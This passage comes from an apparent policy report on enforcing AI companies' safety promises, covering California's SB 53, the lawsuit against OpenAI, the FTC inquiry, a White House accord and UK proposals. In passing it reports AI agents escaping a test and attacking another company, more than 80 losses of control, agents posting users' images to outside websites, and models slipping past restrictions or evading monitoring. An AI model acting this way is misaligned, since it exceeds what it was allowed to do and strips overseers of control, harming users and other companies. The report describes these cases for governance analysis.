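No court has yet ruled on these claims. Bonta sued under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53, under which the state had apparently brought no case by early December. The older laws may suit him better because he is asking for an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas a $1 million fine would leave that decision to OpenAI. OpenAI's public promises still matter to the case because the state argues that they misled people.

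### The incentive to promise less

If a company can be fined for breaking promises it chooses itself, it has a reason to promise less. OpenAI wrote that its May framework was designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and that practices that go beyond the law would stay in the Preparedness Framework. It also described its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. These descriptions may honestly reflect an immature science, but they also make a violation harder to prove.

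Three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had moved its legal obligations into a separate document. The timing suggests the dispute may have prompted this, but there is no direct evidence that it did. OpenAI also needed a document for the European Union's code of practice, and the May framework serves both purposes.

The European code has its own requirements, which limit how little OpenAI can promise. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers OpenAI's statements elsewhere about managing catastrophic risk, so OpenAI can't avoid the ban by moving a claim to the Preparedness Framework. But a company can safely say nothing about an optional safeguard, or say that it "may" use one. Companies weakened their promises to pause in much the same way, and Anthropic did so less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

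Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by setting minimum requirements, but they would then have to decide what counts as a dangerous model or an adequate safeguard. SB 53 leaves those decisions to the companies because they have most of the expertise.

SB 53 also does little to help the state discover violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The law therefore still needs watchdogs to expose violations, but unlike with a voluntary pledge, the attorney general can act on what they find even if the company feels no embarrassment.

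### Other ways to attach consequences

Several other authorities have tried, or proposed, to hold AI companies to their promises. Some of them can already impose consequences.

| Measure | Who can act | What they can impose | Does it depend on the company minding criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court | No, but a rich company may accept the cost |
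| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | The commission | Demands for documents and testimony; a binding order if it proves a violation | No |
| OpenAI's restructuring conditions | California's attorney general | Legal action over the agreement | No, though vague conditions are hard to enforce |
| White House accord | The White House | No announced penalty | Largely |
| UK committee's proposals | Nobody until Parliament legislates | Access, verification and a power to stop | No, if they become law |

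The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices without an AI-specific law. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the test for each. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A company that tells customers its agents run in a "sandboxed" environment may therefore have to show it had good reason to say so.

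The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but said little about the scope. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On 14 October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. In most deception cases it can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company disobeys it.

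Consumer law fits some safety promises better than others. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had posted to outside websites 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, and a user could reasonably say that the company had led them to expect otherwise. It would be harder to show that a promise to pause training had influenced anyone's decision to subscribe to ChatGPT.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated the restructuring conditions with OpenAI, which needed his office's cooperation. OpenAI began as a non-profit and needed California and Delaware not to object when it reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a for-profit company that could later sell shares to the public. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his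 office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California.

One condition gave the foundation a year to appoint another director who did not also sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that only two of the foundation's 11 directors now sit outside the company's board. But OpenAI met the condition, and anyone could check that it had.

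The promise to prioritise safety is much vaguer. The same review criticises OpenAI for disbanding its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack, and reports that critics doubt whether the foundation's safety committee has enough staff. OpenAI could answer that it reorganised the work rather than abandoning it, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. Bonta also had more leverage before the restructuring, because blocking a deal is easier than undoing it.

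The White House accord is voluntary, like the 2023 pledges. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed it on 29 September 2026, the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

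Auditors could supply the monitoring that the 2023 pledges lacked, but their value will depend on what they can see and whether they can publish it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate only 18 days of activity. The groups also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. An auditor hired on similar terms could miss what the public needs to know. The deadlines also leave a month in which companies should have auditors but there are no agreed minimum standards for them to check.

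*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposes stronger powers. It addresses statutory access to AI systems, verification of companies' claims and a power to stop dangerous development or use. Access and verification would make violations easier to detect. A power to stop development or use would also take away the benefit of a violation, so the company couldn't just pay a fine and carry on. But the committee can only make recommendations, and most leading developers are American. Britain could probably keep a model off its own market more easily than it could halt training in California. European regulators have similarly managed to close markets to Clearview but not to collect their fines.

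### The case against legal enforcement

Compliance takes money and skilled staff. SB 53 limits this burden by applying its main duties only to large companies and letting them reuse documents they already publish. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford to write a framework. Independent audits and repeated government inspections would cost more, and could delay useful models as well as dangerous ones.

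The rules could also be wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. In 2024, eight members of Congress told Newsom that the dangers behind SB 1047 were hypothetical. Less than two years later, agents had escaped a test and attacked another company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That doesn't prove it was a good bill, because its audits might not have prevented the attack. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members who had opposed it, don't regret their opposition, and Khanna would prefer federal regulation.

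Broader reporting duties also carry a risk, because officials could easily miss the few cases that mattered if companies had to report every one. Brinsa cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had slipped past restrictions or tried to evade monitoring. Most caused no known harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

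Legal penalties may also discourage candour. OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control, and the state cited that figure in its lawsuit. The FTC plans to ask METR for information, which might make other companies reluctant to let outside researchers in. Aviation avoids this problem by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes, but only if they do so promptly. California accuses OpenAI of withholding details, so the comparison supports protecting voluntary reports more than it supports leniency towards OpenAI.

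A more serious worry is that politicians control enforcement. California's attorney general is elected and can decide whether to enforce SB 53 at all. An ambitious attorney general might sue a famous company for publicity, or ignore a real violation to keep the industry's support. Congress can also override the law, which doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The White House can apply its voluntary accord as strictly or as leniently as it likes.

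Regulators and AI companies also hire from the same small group of experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread knowledge that governments need, but officials may hesitate to confront a company they might later work for.

Letting private groups sue would make enforcement less dependent on one official. The Midas Project could then ask a court whether OpenAI had to publish its loss-of-control assessment, instead of waiting for the attorney general to act. But companies would also face weak lawsuits from competitors and campaigners, and would have another reason to keep their promises vague.
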